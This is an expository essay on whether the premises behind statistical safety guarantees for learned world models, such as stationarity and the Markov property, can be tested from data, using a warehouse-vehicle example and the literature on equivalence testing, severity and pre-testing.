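# Can the premises behind statistical guarantees on learned world models be tested from data?

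## What does a guarantee on a learned world model assume?

A world model is a mathematical description of how a system and its surroundings move from one state to the next. Engineers derive some world models from physical theory and learn others from data, usually logged sequences of states and actions (the record). A probabilistic learned model consists of transition probabilities, which are estimates of how likely each possible next state is, given the current state and action. An engineer can use them to compute the probability of an unwanted event, with a confidence level that depends on the amount of data. The result is a statistical guarantee, such as "with 99% confidence, the chance of a collision on this mission is below 0.8%".

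Strictly, that sentence is a theorem about the model. It applies to the real system only if that system meets certain conditions, the premises of the guarantee, which the sentence does not state. For instance, the world must not change between the logging and the mission, and the logged state must contain everything about the past that matters for the next step. How far the 99% can be trusted depends on whether anyone can check such conditions, and the obvious way to try is with the logged data.

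### From counts to a bound

The standard procedure comes from statistical model checking, a branch of computer science that verifies systems with unknown probabilities by sampling their behaviour. It is usually applied to a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and a probability distribution over next states for each state-action pair.

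*What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) describes how to compute such a guarantee. The method counts how often each state-action pair occurred, n, and how often a given successor followed it, k. The ratio k/n estimates the transition probability, and a confidence interval around it replaces the unknown value with a range. Each interval has a small probability of missing the true value. If these probabilities add up to δ, the probability that at least one interval misses is at most δ (the union bound). A decision process with intervals instead of exact transition probabilities represents a set of ordinary decision processes, and the last step computes the probability of the unwanted event for the worst member of that set. Statisticians use the term "credal set" for a set of distributions that a conclusion must cover in this way.

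Two formulas for the intervals matter below. Hoeffding's inequality works for any average of independent bounded quantities. With error δ on one side, it gives

p ≤ k/n + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ),

where the square root is the margin that Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, derive for the lower side. The exact binomial method, or Clopper-Pearson interval, is specific to yes-or-no counts. Its upper limit is the largest p at which a count of k or fewer still has probability δ. When k is zero, that probability is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the limit is p = 1 − δ^(1/n). Meggendorfer and colleagues found the exact method tighter when the observed frequency is close to 0 or 1, which is where most safety-relevant events lie.

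### A warehouse vehicle

As an example, suppose a vehicle drives around a warehouse under a fixed controller. At each step it is in one of three states: clear, conflict (a person or another vehicle has entered its path) or collision. A conflict resolves in one step, either back to clear or into a collision. The model therefore has two unknown numbers, the probability of entering a conflict from clear and the probability that a conflict ends in a collision. The record has 100,000 steps from clear, of which 1,000 led to a conflict, and none of those conflicts ended in a collision. The developer allows an error of 0.005 for the bound on each probability.

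The observed entry frequency is 0.01 and the Hoeffding margin is √(ln 200 / 200,000) ≈ 0.0051, so the upper limit on the entry probability is 0.0151. For the collision probability per conflict, the exact method gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.005^(1/1000) ≈ 0.0053. The risk rises with either probability, so the worst model has both at their upper limits. A 100-step mission offers at most 100 chances to enter a conflict, so the risk is at most 100 × 0.0151 × 0.0053, or about 0.8%. Solving the three-state chain exactly gives 0.78%, which is close to this bound. The two error probabilities sum to 0.01, so the bound holds with 99% confidence.

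The record contains no collisions, so the 0.8% figure comes entirely from the limits of the data. It also depends on the choice of formula. With the same record and premises, the mission risk would have been near 8% if Hoeffding's inequality had been applied to both numbers, and just under 0.6% if the exact method had been applied to both.

The two percentages in the guarantee refer to different things. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, recommend writing them as nested probabilities:

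Pr over data collection [ Pr over missions [no collision] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ,

with α = 0.008 and δ = 0.01 for the vehicle. If the developer repeated the whole logging exercise many times and computed a fresh bound each time, at least 99% of those bounds would be correct. That is, they would be correct if the premises held.

### Where the premises enter

When the developer pools 100,000 steps into one count, they assume stationarity. This means that the probabilities governing the process do not change over time. If the warehouse changed its layout halfway through, 0.01 is an average of two rates and may not match either. The developer assumes stationarity again later, when they use numbers from the record in a calculation about a future mission.

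The Markov property is the premise that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) relies on it to treat the successors observed at one state-action pair as independent draws from one distribution, although the samples come from continuous runs through the system. For the vehicle, it means that a conflict is equally dangerous whether the previous one happened two steps or two hours ago. If that is false, the 1,000 logged conflicts are a mixture of milder and more dangerous kinds, and a mission with a different mixture has a different risk. Applying the property to the log also assumes that the log records the state correctly, which is false if a sensor misses some conflicts and they are logged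 as clear. Kueffner and colleagues note that all the methods in this family require exact knowledge of the current state at every step.

Both interval formulas need independent draws. Independence follows from stationarity, the Markov property and a correctly logged state. If the state is too coarse, the developer has to assume something weaker, usually mixing, which means that the dependence between two stretches of the process fades as the time between them grows. The observations then carry less information than the same number of independent ones. Suppose conflicts come in clusters of ten, and all ten have the same outcome because one badly parked forklift causes them. The 1,000 conflicts then amount to 100 independent ones, the limit per conflict rises from 0.0053 to 0.0516, and the mission bound rises from 0.8% to about 8% even if the entry bound doesn't change.

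The literature also uses two related premises, ergodicity and exchangeability. Ergodicity means that averages over one endless run equal averages over all possible runs. A developer needs this premise when using one long log from a single vehicle to represent a fleet. Exchangeability means that the joint probability of the observations does not depend on their order. It is weaker than independence with a common distribution, but it is enough for some methods.

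Coverage concerns what the record leaves out. If a new controller swerves where the old one braked, the 1,000 conflicts are uninformative because none of them shows what swerving does. Kueffner and colleagues point out that a single unseen action can change the result completely. In *Dual-Frontier*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove a related result about agents that plan with a learned world model. They construct a family of worlds that produce identical records however long the agent runs, but differ in whether the agent's decision rule or its world model caused its performance shortfall. The difference can lie entirely in actions the agent never tried, so more data of the same kind does not help. Their certificate therefore requires a set number of samples for every state-action pair, and they assume the task is finite and stationary.

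A model can also leave out transitions that are possible. The developer of the vehicle model chose not to include an arrow from clear straight to collision, which rules out, say, a pallet falling from a rack. Had the developer allowed that transition, seeing none in 100,000 steps would have given an upper limit of 0.000053 on its probability per step. Over a 100-step mission, that would add 0.5 percentage points and bring the bound to about 1.3%, at 98.5% confidence. This increase is modest, but Kueffner and colleagues observe that over an unlimited horizon, guarantees of this type are impossible in general unless we know which transitions are possible, or have a positive lower bound on the probability of every possible one, because finite samples can never exclude a rare unseen transition.

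Such a lower bound is one of several constants that analysts put into the calculation by hand. Some methods need the mixing time, roughly how long the dependence takes to fade, which Meggendorfer and colleagues remark is as hard to compute as the risk itself. Continuous systems usually need a smoothness bound. A real vehicle's position and speed vary continuously, so the developer groups similar situations into cells and counts within each. To treat a cell as one state, the developer has to assume a Lipschitz constant L, which means that shifting the state by a distance d changes the predictions by at most L × d. The three-state model relies on a cruder assumption of the same sort, because it puts every obstacle-free situation under "clear".

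The last premise of both formulas is that the sample size is fixed in advance. The developer can ensure this, unlike stationarity. If the developer recomputes the bound every night and stops logging on the first night it drops below the limit, the stated error no longer applies, because the stopping point was chosen for its favourable result. Kueffner and colleagues found this mistake in most of the published methods that alternate sampling with inference, and they argue that it invalidates those methods' correctness proofs. They could not find a case in which the tools built on Hoeffding's inequality failed reliably, because that inequality is so conservative. The mistake can be fixed with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are valid at all sample sizes simultaneously. Using one, their implementation needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best.

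### The logical form, and how often researchers state it

Li and colleagues give the general pattern. Let Ĝ be a guarantee established on a model and its data, A the assumptions, and G the corresponding claim about the real system in its real environment. Then

(model and data satisfy Ĝ) and (A holds) ⇒ (system and environment satisfy G).

In the vehicle example, Ĝ is the worst-case calculation, A is the claim that all the premises above hold, and G is the claim that the true collision risk is below 0.8%. The implication holds in only one direction, so if a premise fails, the true risk may still be below 0.8%, but the calculation no longer gives a reason to think so.

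To see what researchers assume in practice, Li and colleagues reviewed 104 papers on cyber-physical systems (computer-controlled machines such as vehicles and robots), published from 2014 to 2024 in control, verification and runtime assurance. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees by hand, labelled them, and tried to write each assumption formally. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, with 27% of the labels. Modelling accounted for 53.8% of the assumption labels and sensing and perception for only 8.5%, so researchers seldom state the premise that the logged state is correct.

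Li and colleagues' main figure on uncertainty is that probability, distributions and statistics together make up 14.1% of the 2,299 language features they needed to formalise the assumptions. They conclude that authors often express uncertainty indirectly, as a fixed worst-case bound, and that readers then cannot tell what degree of assurance a claim has. The conclusion is plausible, but the percentage supports it less than it appears to, because an assumption has more than five features on average. If each feature counts at most once per assumption, probability alone occurs in about 154 of the 423 assumptions, or more than a third. Li and colleagues describe these features as fairly frequent in one passage and scarce in another. They also caution that their sample favours papers with explicit guarantees, and that page limits may explain some omissions.

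In their method, an assumption must be falsifiable, and they excluded statements that were not. Their standard example, that data in operation follow the same distribution as the training data, qualifies because tests for distribution shift exist. But some premises of the vehicle's guarantee cannot be tested at all.

### Guaranteed safe AI

A proposal for advanced AI has the same conditional structure. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of high-stakes AI systems should have to supply a positive safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It also argues that testing alone cannot provide such a case. It proposes using a world model, a safety specification (a mathematical description of acceptable effects) and a verifier, which produces an auditable proof that the AI system satisfies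 the specification relative to the world model. The world model, as the paper defines it, should cover every potential future effect that matters to the specification and err on the conservative side where feasible.

They write that a million miles without an intervention supports a low failure rate only while road conditions stay the same. Human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them, so they say developers should assume that the distribution of inputs will shift. But a world model learned from the log of those miles has the same weakness. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes physics simulators, which may come with explicit conditions of validity, from learned simulators, which depend on assumptions about data and generalisation. Even with a learned model, the proposal still has an advantage over testing,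 because its premises are about a definite object.

The best-known attempt to build this has changed course. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple has been a programme director, funds a programme called Safeguarded AI. Its current director, Ammann, writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the original 2024 thesis was to show that frontier AI could deliver economic value in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. In November 2025 ARIA called off the selection of a dedicated machine-learning team because it now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive in frontier models anyway (ARIA, 2025). The programme page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says the revised thesis focuses on tooling and on cybersecurity, where much of the world model is presumably readable program code. The programme is still running, and the funding page of ARIA's *Safeguarded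 AI* gives 31 October 2026 as the cut-off for the current round of proposals.

Dalrymple has sounded less hopeful. In January 2026, Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* reported his view that the science needed to assume advanced systems are reliable is unlikely to arrive in time, and that controlling the downsides is the next best thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists formal verification among the techniques that "have seen little use to date in production systems".

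### The vocabulary of testing

A statistical test of a premise either rejects the premise or does not, based on the record. Its level is the largest probability of rejecting the premise when it is true. Its power is the probability of rejecting the premise when it is false in a specified way.

Suppose the developer tests stationarity by comparing the number of conflicts in the first 50,000 steps from clear with the number in the second 50,000. With a constant entry probability of 0.01, the two counts differ by more than about 62 only one time in twenty, so a test that rejects beyond that difference has a level of 0.05. If the probability rose from 0.010 to 0.011 halfway through, the test rejects about a third of the time, and if it rose to 0.012, more than 85% of the time. If the probability doubles every night and falls back every morning, the two halves have similar counts and the power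 is no better than the level. A figure for power therefore always applies to a particular way in which the premise is false. The general alternative is the set of all the ways in which a premise could be false.

Low power does not matter when the departures a test misses are within the tolerance, which is the largest departure from a premise that would leave the decision based on the guarantee unchanged. If the warehouse accepts a risk of 1% per mission, the entry probability could rise to 0.0189 without changing the decision, so a drift from 0.010 to 0.011 is harmless even if the test misses it. The danger of each conflict, the other factor in the calculation, is harder to test. With no collision in either half of the record, the developer has nothing to compare, and even if the danger rose fourfold, from 0.0005 to 0.002, the record would still contain no collisions more than one time in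 four. Belief that the danger stayed constant is therefore largely residual trust, which rests on argument or knowledge of the warehouse rather than on a test.

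## What is a passed test worth?

Suppose the developer of the warehouse vehicle compares the two halves of the record and the stationarity test does not reject. This pass supports the guarantee only if the test would probably have detected any departure from stationarity large enough to invalidate the guarantee. For the vehicle, simple arithmetic gives the size of the smallest such departure and the amount of data needed to detect it.

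### How large a departure the guarantee can absorb

Statisticians often measure the gap between two distributions by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one set of outcomes. Let e be the largest distance, at any step of a mission, between the real next-step probabilities and the model's. Now imagine drawing each step of the model and each step of the real system together, so that they coincide as often as possible. At distance e they can coincide with probability 1 − e, so the two runs are still identical after T steps with probability at least (1 − e)ᵀ. Only after they separate can one run contain a collision and the other not. The two risks therefore differ by at most

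1 − (1 − e)ᵀ ≤ Te.

Bian and Abate (2017) prove this bound in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* for Markov chains with finite or continuous states. The argument also works when the real process is neither stationary nor Markov, as long as its next-step probabilities, given its full history, stay within e of the model's, so e covers failures of both premises.

The vehicle's bound is 0.8% and the warehouse accepts 1%, which leaves 0.2 percentage points. Over 100 steps, e must stay under 0.002/100 = 0.00002. The 0.8% already covers every model in the credal set, so e is the distance to the nearest model in the set.

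No smaller bound holds in general. Bian and Abate give an example that attains it, in which one state never leads to the bad event and its near-copy leads there with probability e at every step. In the warehouse, the bad event could be a pallet falling on the vehicle. Most departures do less harm. In Bian and Abate's case study, a weather model with a three-day horizon, the formula allowed an error of 0.003 and the actual error was 0.0004. For the vehicle, the 1% limit allows the entry probability to rise by 0.0089, from 0.010 to 0.0189. This rise is more than 400 times as large as the tolerance of 0.00002, because few conflicts can end in a collision. The tolerance therefore depends on what the developer is prepared to assume about the form of the departure, and it is 0.00002 if the developer assumes nothing.

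The way of measuring e matters too. Bian and Abate examine a looser definition from earlier work, which compares probabilities only on whole groups of states linked by chains of resemblance. Under that definition, one state can be certain to reach a target within two steps while its supposed near-copy never reaches it, however small e is.

### How much data a test needs

If an event has probability p, its observed frequency in n independent trials has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Detecting a departure of size e requires a standard error about as small as e, which takes roughly p(1 − p)/e² trials. The vehicle's record has 100,000 steps. It would need of the order of 1/e², or 2.5 billion, in the worst case, where p is near one half, and about p/e², or 25 million, for an event of probability 0.01.

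Even these figures are underestimates. At 25 million steps the departure equals one standard error, and a one-sided test at the 0.05 level has only 26% power. Reaching 80% power takes about six times as many steps. At 100,000 steps the power is 5.7%, so the test would reject almost as often if there were no departure.

Suppose falling pallets hit the vehicle with probability 0.00002 per step, and the software logs each hit as an ordinary conflict that cleared. The mission risk is then 0.2 percentage points higher than the model implies, but the only sign of this in the record is a rise in the frequency of conflicts from 0.01 to 0.01002. Better logging would help far more here than a longer log. If the software logs each hit as a collision, a single case refutes a model that rules such collisions out, and 100,000 steps contain at least one with a probability of 86%. The number of steps needed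 to detect the problem drops from the order of p/e² to the order of 1/e, here from 25 million to 50,000.

Bian and Abate's analysis also implies a limit on what can be learned from a single mission. If a fair coin decides which of two models produces a run, the best guess after seeing the run is right with probability ½ + ½d, where d is the total variation distance between the two distributions of whole runs. With d = 0.002, the guess is right 50.1% of the time. The difference in risk between the models is also at most d, so a departure that only just exceeds the tolerance can be almost undetectable from one mission, and the developer needs evidence from many.

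A pass on the existing record still supports a weaker statement. With 100,000 steps, a one-sided test of the entry frequency has 80% power to detect a rise of about 0.0008. If the developer assumes nothing about the extra events, a rise of that size could add more than 7 percentage points to the mission risk. If the developer knows that the extra events are ordinary conflicts, the test needs to rule out only a rise to 0.0189, and about a thousand steps would be enough.

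### What a pass does to the odds

Bayes' rule converts power into a degree of belief. Suppose that before the test the developer puts the chance of a harmful departure at π, and regards the premise as true otherwise. After a pass, the chance is

π(1 − power) / [π(1 − power) + (1 − π)(1 − level)].

With π = 20%, a level of 0.05 and a power of 0.3, the probability that the premise is false after a passed test is 0.14/0.90, or 15.6%. With a power of 0.9, it is 0.02/0.78, or 2.6%. With the 5.7% power that the record has against the mislabelled pallets, it is 19.9%, barely below the initial 20%, so the developer has learned practically nothing.

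The guarantee's error probability was 1%, much smaller than the 15.6% chance that the premise fails harmfully. For a passed test to reduce the chance of harmful failure from 20% to 1%, the test would need a power of 96%.

One way to increase a test's power is to raise its level. In a one-sided test with normally distributed errors, raising the level from 0.05 to 0.20 increases a power of 0.3 to about 0.61, and the chance of a harmful departure after a pass falls from 15.6% to 10.9%, but the test then rejects one true premise in five. Shamsudheen and Hennig (2023), in *Should We Test the Model Assumptions Before Running a Model-based Test?*, cite earlier studies that recommend raising the level for tests of normality (whether data follow the bell curve) and autocorrelation (whether successive errors depend on each other).

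The 20% in this calculation is a judgement, and the power has to be an average over all the harmful departures the developer considers possible, weighted by how likely each is. Departures that the test cannot detect limit how low the chance of harm can be after a pass. Suppose a quarter of the 20% comes from patterns that a comparison of halves cannot detect, such as a conflict rate that is twice as high every night as during the day. Even with perfect power against everything else, a pass then leaves a 5.9% chance of harm, and running the same comparison on more data does not lower it.

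### Equivalence testing

Passing a test does not show that a premise is true, because nearly every premise passes when there is little enough data. The psychologist Jacob Cohen warned in 1988 that inferring "no difference" from a non-significant result is "always strictly invalid", and also misleading in practice unless the test has high power. He recommended choosing in advance the largest effect one would still call negligible, then collecting enough data to have a high chance of detecting an effect of that size. A non-significant result then supports the claim that the effect is no larger than that.

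The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo quotes Cohen in a blog post answering an objection by the epidemiologist Sander Greenland. Greenland argued that a test with high power against an alternative can fail to reject the null hypothesis even when the data fit the alternative better. This could easily happen with the vehicle's record. The comparison of halves has a power of about 87% against a rise in probability from 0.010 to 0.012, but it would not reject a constant probability if the second half had 60 more conflicts than the first. That difference is closer to the 100 expected under the rise than to the 0 expected under a constant probability.

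Mayo (2016) replies in *Nonsignificance Plus High Power Does Not Imply Support for the Null* that Cohen's reasoning supports only the claim that the difference is below a stated size, not the claim that there is no difference. She shows that this reasoning has the same logic as a significance test with the two hypotheses swapped, which statisticians call an equivalence test. The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that the departure is at least as large as the tolerance, and the developer has to collect enough evidence to reject it.

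In an ordinary test of a premise, the significance level limits false alarms, but nothing limits the chance of missing a harmful departure. In an equivalence test, the level limits the chance of certifying a premise that is off by more than the tolerance. The equivalence test also gives developers more incentive to collect data, because a developer with a short record will usually pass the ordinary test and fail the equivalence test.

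Suppose each half of the vehicle's record has exactly 500 conflicts. The difference in frequency is zero, with a standard error of 0.00063, so the upper 95% limit on the rise is 0.0010. The equivalence test passes easily if the developer can defend a tolerance of 0.0089 on the ground that only the frequency of ordinary conflicts may have changed. With a tolerance of 0.00002, the test fails even though the two halves have the same number of conflicts. To pass at that tolerance, the record would need about 270 million steps, even if the halves still matched exactly.

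The guarantee already has this form. Setting an upper limit of 0.0053 on the danger per conflict amounts to rejecting every larger value at the 0.005 level. A developer who then checks the premises with ordinary tests holds them to a weaker standard of proof than the numbers that depend on them.

An equivalence test still needs a tolerance fixed before anyone sees the result, and Mayo points out that such a tolerance is not always available. The test also applies only to the departure it measures, so two matching halves do not rule out the nightly doubling.

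### Severity

The requirement that a test should probably have found the fault is central to Deborah Mayo's philosophy of statistics, which she calls error statistics. In the review collection *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (Gelman, Haig and colleagues, 2019), the psychologist Brian Haig explains that, for Mayo, a claim has passed a severe test to the extent that the test would probably have exposed any flaws in the claim. Error statisticians use probability to describe how well a method detects errors, not what anyone believes, so they would reject the 20% in the Bayes calculation.

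Severity refines power by using the observed result in place of the cut-off. For a test that did not reject, the severity of the claim "the rise is below 0.002" is the probability of a larger difference than the one observed, if the rise were exactly 0.002. The severity is about 89% when the second half has 60 more conflicts than the first, and 99.9% when the counts are equal. Mayo considers power too coarse because it is about 87% in both cases.

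Mayo relies on the economist Aris Spanos's work on misspecification tests, which check a statistical model's assumptions. *Intro to Misspecification Testing* (Mayo 2012) begins with a regression of the US population on an undisclosed variable. The regression explains 99.5% of the variation and its coefficients are highly significant, but Mayo argues that these results are unreliable unless the model's assumptions hold for the data. The task is then to test the model against every other model that could have produced the data. Since nobody can check every alternative, Spanos sorts the assumptions into three groups (the form of the distribution, dependence between observations, and change over time) and looks for signs of violations in each.

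An anonymous commenter on the post objected that any test has power in only a finite number of directions. Spanos answered that a well-chosen partition of the possible models eliminates infinitely many of them at a time. The commenter replied that such broad categories dilute the specific departure one is looking for, so power may still be low. For guarantees, the commenter's argument is stronger, because eliminating a category in the severe sense requires high power against its harmful members, and the statistician David Freedman proved that diagnostic tests cannot have much power against general alternatives. Shamsudheen and Hennig write that they know of no results on how severe misspecification tests are.

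Christian Hennig, who also took part in that discussion, disputes the aim as well. He holds that no model assumption is ever exactly true, so a check should separate the violations that would mislead the later analysis from those that would not. Spanos uses a similar criterion, calling a model adequate when the actual error probabilities of the inference are near the stated ones. Under both views, whether the vehicle's model is adequate depends on the tolerance.

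### Testing first and then proceeding

The developer publishes the guarantee only if the tests pass. Economists have studied how this kind of selection affects results from difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an outcome where a policy took effect with the change where it did not. The method relies on the premise of parallel trends, that both groups would have changed equally without the policy. Nobody can observe that, so economists test whether the groups moved in parallel in the years before the policy. The documentation for did, a software package for such analyses, warns that the premise can hold in those years and still fail in the period where the analyst needs it. Likewise, stationarity can hold in the log a developer tests and fail in next month's missions, where the developer applies the guarantee.

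Roth (2022), in *Pretest with Caution*, measured how much protection the pre-test gives. He found 70 papers in three leading economics journals that included the kind of plot used for the pre-test, and could analyse 12 of them in full. None of the 12 discussed how large a difference in trends its data could rule out. For each of these papers, he simulated data with the paper's error structure and a straight-line difference in trends just steep enough for the pre-test to detect it 50% or 80% of the time.

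Under trends that the pre-test would miss half the time, the 95% confidence intervals for the average effect missed the truth between 9% and 76% of the time, depending on the paper, instead of the intended 5%. Under trends that the test catches 80% of the time, the intervals missed the truth more than half the time in 10 of the 12 papers, and the bias was often as large as the effect that the paper had reported. So knowing that a test has 80% power, the conventional target, is of little use without also knowing how much harm a departure of that size does.

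A pass can also make matters worse. In most of the papers, the bias among simulated data sets that passed was larger than the bias among all of them. For the steepness that the test catches half the time, the extra bias in the average effect was as much as 48%, and in the first period after the policy as much as 103%. Roth derives the reason. With one period before the policy and one after,

mean estimate after a pass = true effect + bias from the trend + (C/V) × (mean earlier estimate after a pass − true earlier difference),

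where V is the variance of the earlier estimate and C its covariance with the later one. If the true earlier difference is negative, the data sets that pass are mostly those in which noise pushed its estimate up towards zero. When C is positive, the same noise pushes the estimated effect up as well, in the direction of the existing bias. Roth proves that this always happens when the trend runs steadily in one direction and all estimates have equal variances and equal positive covariances.

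Whether this weakens the vehicle's guarantee depends on which data the developer uses. Suppose the entry probability rose from 0.010 to 0.012 halfway through. Records that pass the comparison of halves would then have, on average, about 570 conflicts in the second half instead of the expected 600. A developer who passes the test and estimates the current rate from the second half alone would get a figure about 5% too low. The total count hardly changes, at 1,095 instead of 1,100, because the sum of two equal halves is almost uncorrelated with their difference. Selection therefore has little effect on the pooled estimate, but that estimate still averages the old and new rates.

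Roth acknowledges two limits to his evidence. Journals may prefer papers whose pre-tests passed, so his sample may over-represent weak tests, and his main simulations cover only straight-line trends. Trends that steepen over time would be harder to detect and do more damage. He also shows that screening can help when only some studies satisfy the premise, because a powerful pre-test removes many of the others. By the same Bayes calculation as before, this benefit disappears when nearly all studies have the same flaw, or when the test passes flawed and sound studies about equally often.

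Shamsudheen and Hennig review the wider literature on combined procedures, in which a preliminary test decides which main test to run. They start from what they call the misspecification paradox. Even if a premise is true, discarding the data sets that fail the check changes the distribution of the rest, so the premise becomes false for the data the analyst goes on to use. They do not think this rules out combined procedures. The change is negligible when the check and the main analysis are nearly independent, and they judge a combined procedure by how often it leads to the wrong conclusion.

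By that standard the results are mixed. Preliminary tests for equal variances before comparing two means help so little that one study in the review recommends never using them. The usual check is poor at detecting the differences in variance that matter, and researchers lose almost nothing by using a main test that does not assume equal variances. In cross-over trials, where each patient receives both treatments in turn, a popular check for lingering effects of the first treatment depended so strongly on the main comparison that it raised the false positive rate. Checks for autocorrelation in regression did better. In simulations, running the check and then choosing the main test based on its result performed about as well as using whichever of the two main tests suited the data.

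Their own simulation shows how correctly rejecting a premise can do harm. They compared two groups of 20 and 30 observations, using a t-test if the data passed a check for normality and a rank-based test if they did not. With exponentially distributed data, which are far from normal, the check usually rejected normality, so the rank test was used. That test missed a real difference 49% of the time, while the t-test would have missed it 34% of the time despite its false premise. With mildly skewed data, choosing the test this way missed fewer real differences than always using either test, but produced slightly more false positives (5.3% instead of 5%). A developer should therefore decide before testing a premise what will replace the guarantee if the premise fails, and check that the replacement is better.

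Some recent work avoids a pass-or-fail decision. *Integrating Diagnostic Checks into Estimation* (2026) uses the covariance between a check and an estimate, the source of the extra bias in Roth's formula, to incorporate the check's result into the estimate. In software reliability, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) recommends recomputing the claim with a slightly more general model that relaxes the doubtful premise. If confidence in the claim falls sharply, that confidence depended on the premise, whether or not a test would have rejected the premise.

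The developer can also avoid the selection effect by testing the premises on one part of the data and computing the guarantee from another. Shamsudheen and Hennig call this a valuable option where the data allow it. However, splitting the data leaves less for computing the guarantee, and the developer still has to assume that both parts follow the same model.

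## Can data show that the world's behaviour does not change?

The guarantee requires stationarity during both the logging and the later missions. The record contains no data from those missions, so a test can only check for stationarity during the logging period.

Time series statisticians define stationarity more strictly than the guarantee needs. They call a process stationary if the joint distribution of any stretch of observations does not depend on when the stretch begins. A vehicle that starts every shift in the clear state violates this even if its transition probabilities never change, because it cannot be in conflict at the first step but is in conflict about 1% of the time later on. But many tests check less than the definition requires. Shen and Wirjanto (*Stationarity as a Path Property with Applications in Time Series Analysis*, 2015) note that much of the literature tests only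 second-order stationarity, which concerns averages, variances and correlations.

### Unit-root tests

The best-known tests look for a particular kind of drift. Suppose the developer measures the vehicle's braking distance once a day, and let y be its deviation from the long-run average. A simple model is

yₜ = ρyₜ₋₁ + εₜ,

where εₜ is an independent daily shock. If ρ is below 1 (and above −1), each deviation shrinks over time and the series settles into stationary behaviour. If ρ = 1, the series has a unit root. It is then a random walk, in which shocks accumulate and the variance grows every day.

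The Dickey-Fuller test takes the random walk, ρ = 1, as its null hypothesis. Subtracting yₜ₋₁ from both sides of yₜ = ρyₜ₋₁ + εₜ gives a daily change of (ρ − 1)yₜ₋₁ + εₜ, so the analyst regresses the change on the previous day's value and divides the estimated coefficient by its standard error. A strongly negative ratio is evidence of a pull back towards the average. The ratio does not follow the usual bell curve when ρ = 1, so the 5% cut-off is about −2.9 instead of −1.6 if the analyst also estimates the average.

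The KPSS test (named after Kwiatkowski, Phillips, Schmidt and Shin) takes stationarity as its null hypothesis. The analyst subtracts the average and forms the running sums Sₜ of what remains. In a stationary series positive and negative deviations largely cancel, and in a random walk they pile up. The statistic is

(S₁² + … + Sₙ²) / (n²v),

where v is an estimate of the long-run variance, and the test rejects stationarity when the result is above about 0.46.

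With a short record, both tests often fail to reject, so the developer can report either that the braking distance may be stationary or that it may be a random walk. The Dickey-Fuller test is closer to the equivalence tests described earlier because the developer needs evidence to reject drift.

Both tests are weak when ρ is close to 1, and so is every other test. Suppose the shocks are normally distributed and both series start at zero. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between the two distributions of n-day records is at most (1 − ρ)n/√8. A test's power can exceed its level by no more than this distance. With ρ = 0.999 and 100 days of data, the distance is at most 0.035, so no test at the 0.05 level can have more than 8.5% power, whichever hypothesis it takes as the null. Reaching 80% power would take at least 2,100 days, or nearly six years.

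The harm from confusing the two series depends on how long the vehicle will be in service. After 100 days, the typical deviation is 10 times the size of a daily shock for the random walk and 9.5 times for the series with ρ = 0.999, so the harm is small. After ten years, it is 60 times for the random walk and 22 times for the other series.

A more basic problem with these tests is that the vehicle's main record, a log of conflicts, is nothing like a random walk. Shen and Wirjanto point out that the unit-root concept is specific to linear autoregressive models, such as the equation above, with shocks of finite variance. If the entry probability doubled halfway through the record, successive steps would still be almost uncorrelated, and a Dickey-Fuller test would decisively reject the unit root even though the record is non-stationary in another way.

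### Change-point tests

A change-point test looks for a date at which the process changed. For every candidate date u in a record of n observations, the analyst estimates the quantity of interest from the data before u and again from the data after u. For an average, the statistic is the largest value over all u of

√(u(n − u))/n × |average after u − average before u|.

If the observations are independent, the difference between the two averages has a standard error proportional to √(n/(u(n − u))), which is large when either side has few observations. Multiplying by the weight in front makes this error the same at every date, so the maximum doesn't simply pick out the date with the least data on one side.

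Searching over dates lets the test detect changes that happen away from the middle of the record, but makes it less likely to detect a change at the middle. When the developer compares the two halves of the record, the date is fixed in advance and a difference of 1.96 standard errors is significant. A search takes the largest of many differences, which will often exceed 1.96 by chance, so the cut-off rises to about 3 if the search covers the middle 80% of the record. The power to detect a rise in the entry probability from 0.010 to 0.012 halfway through the record then falls from about 87% to about 50%.

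The test is much worse at detecting late changes. The weight is 0.5 for a change in the middle and 0.1 for a change 1% before the end, so the later change must be five times as large to produce the same statistic. Analysts also usually don't test for a change near either end, because estimates from so few observations are unreliable. If the developer excludes the first and last tenth, a change in only the last 1,000 steps is averaged over at least 10,000. The entry probability would have to rise from 0.01 to about 0.05 in those 1,000 steps for the test to have about 80% power.

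This is a problem for a guarantee because the end of the record is closest to deployment. A change in the last week will probably still be in effect when the missions begin, while one from halfway through the record may have reversed by then.

### The last 50 conflicts

A late change in the danger per conflict is even harder to detect when the record contains no collisions. Suppose new shelving blocks the view at a junction, and the probability that a conflict ends in a collision rises to 0.02 for the last 50 of the 1,000 conflicts. That is almost four times the certified bound of 0.0053, and it raises the true mission risk to about 2%, twice what the warehouse accepts. The probability that all 50 conflicts still end without a collision is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. In that case the record is identical to the one the developer certified, so no test on it can detect the change.

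Even a collision in the last 50 conflicts would be weak evidence of a change. If the danger is constant, a single collision is equally likely in any of the 1,000 conflicts, so it has a 5% chance of falling in the last 50. That is borderline at the conventional significance level, even for a developer who suspected those 50 conflicts beforehand. Two collisions, both in the last 50, would be convincing (the probability under constant danger is about 0.25%), but the chance of seeing two or more is only 26%.

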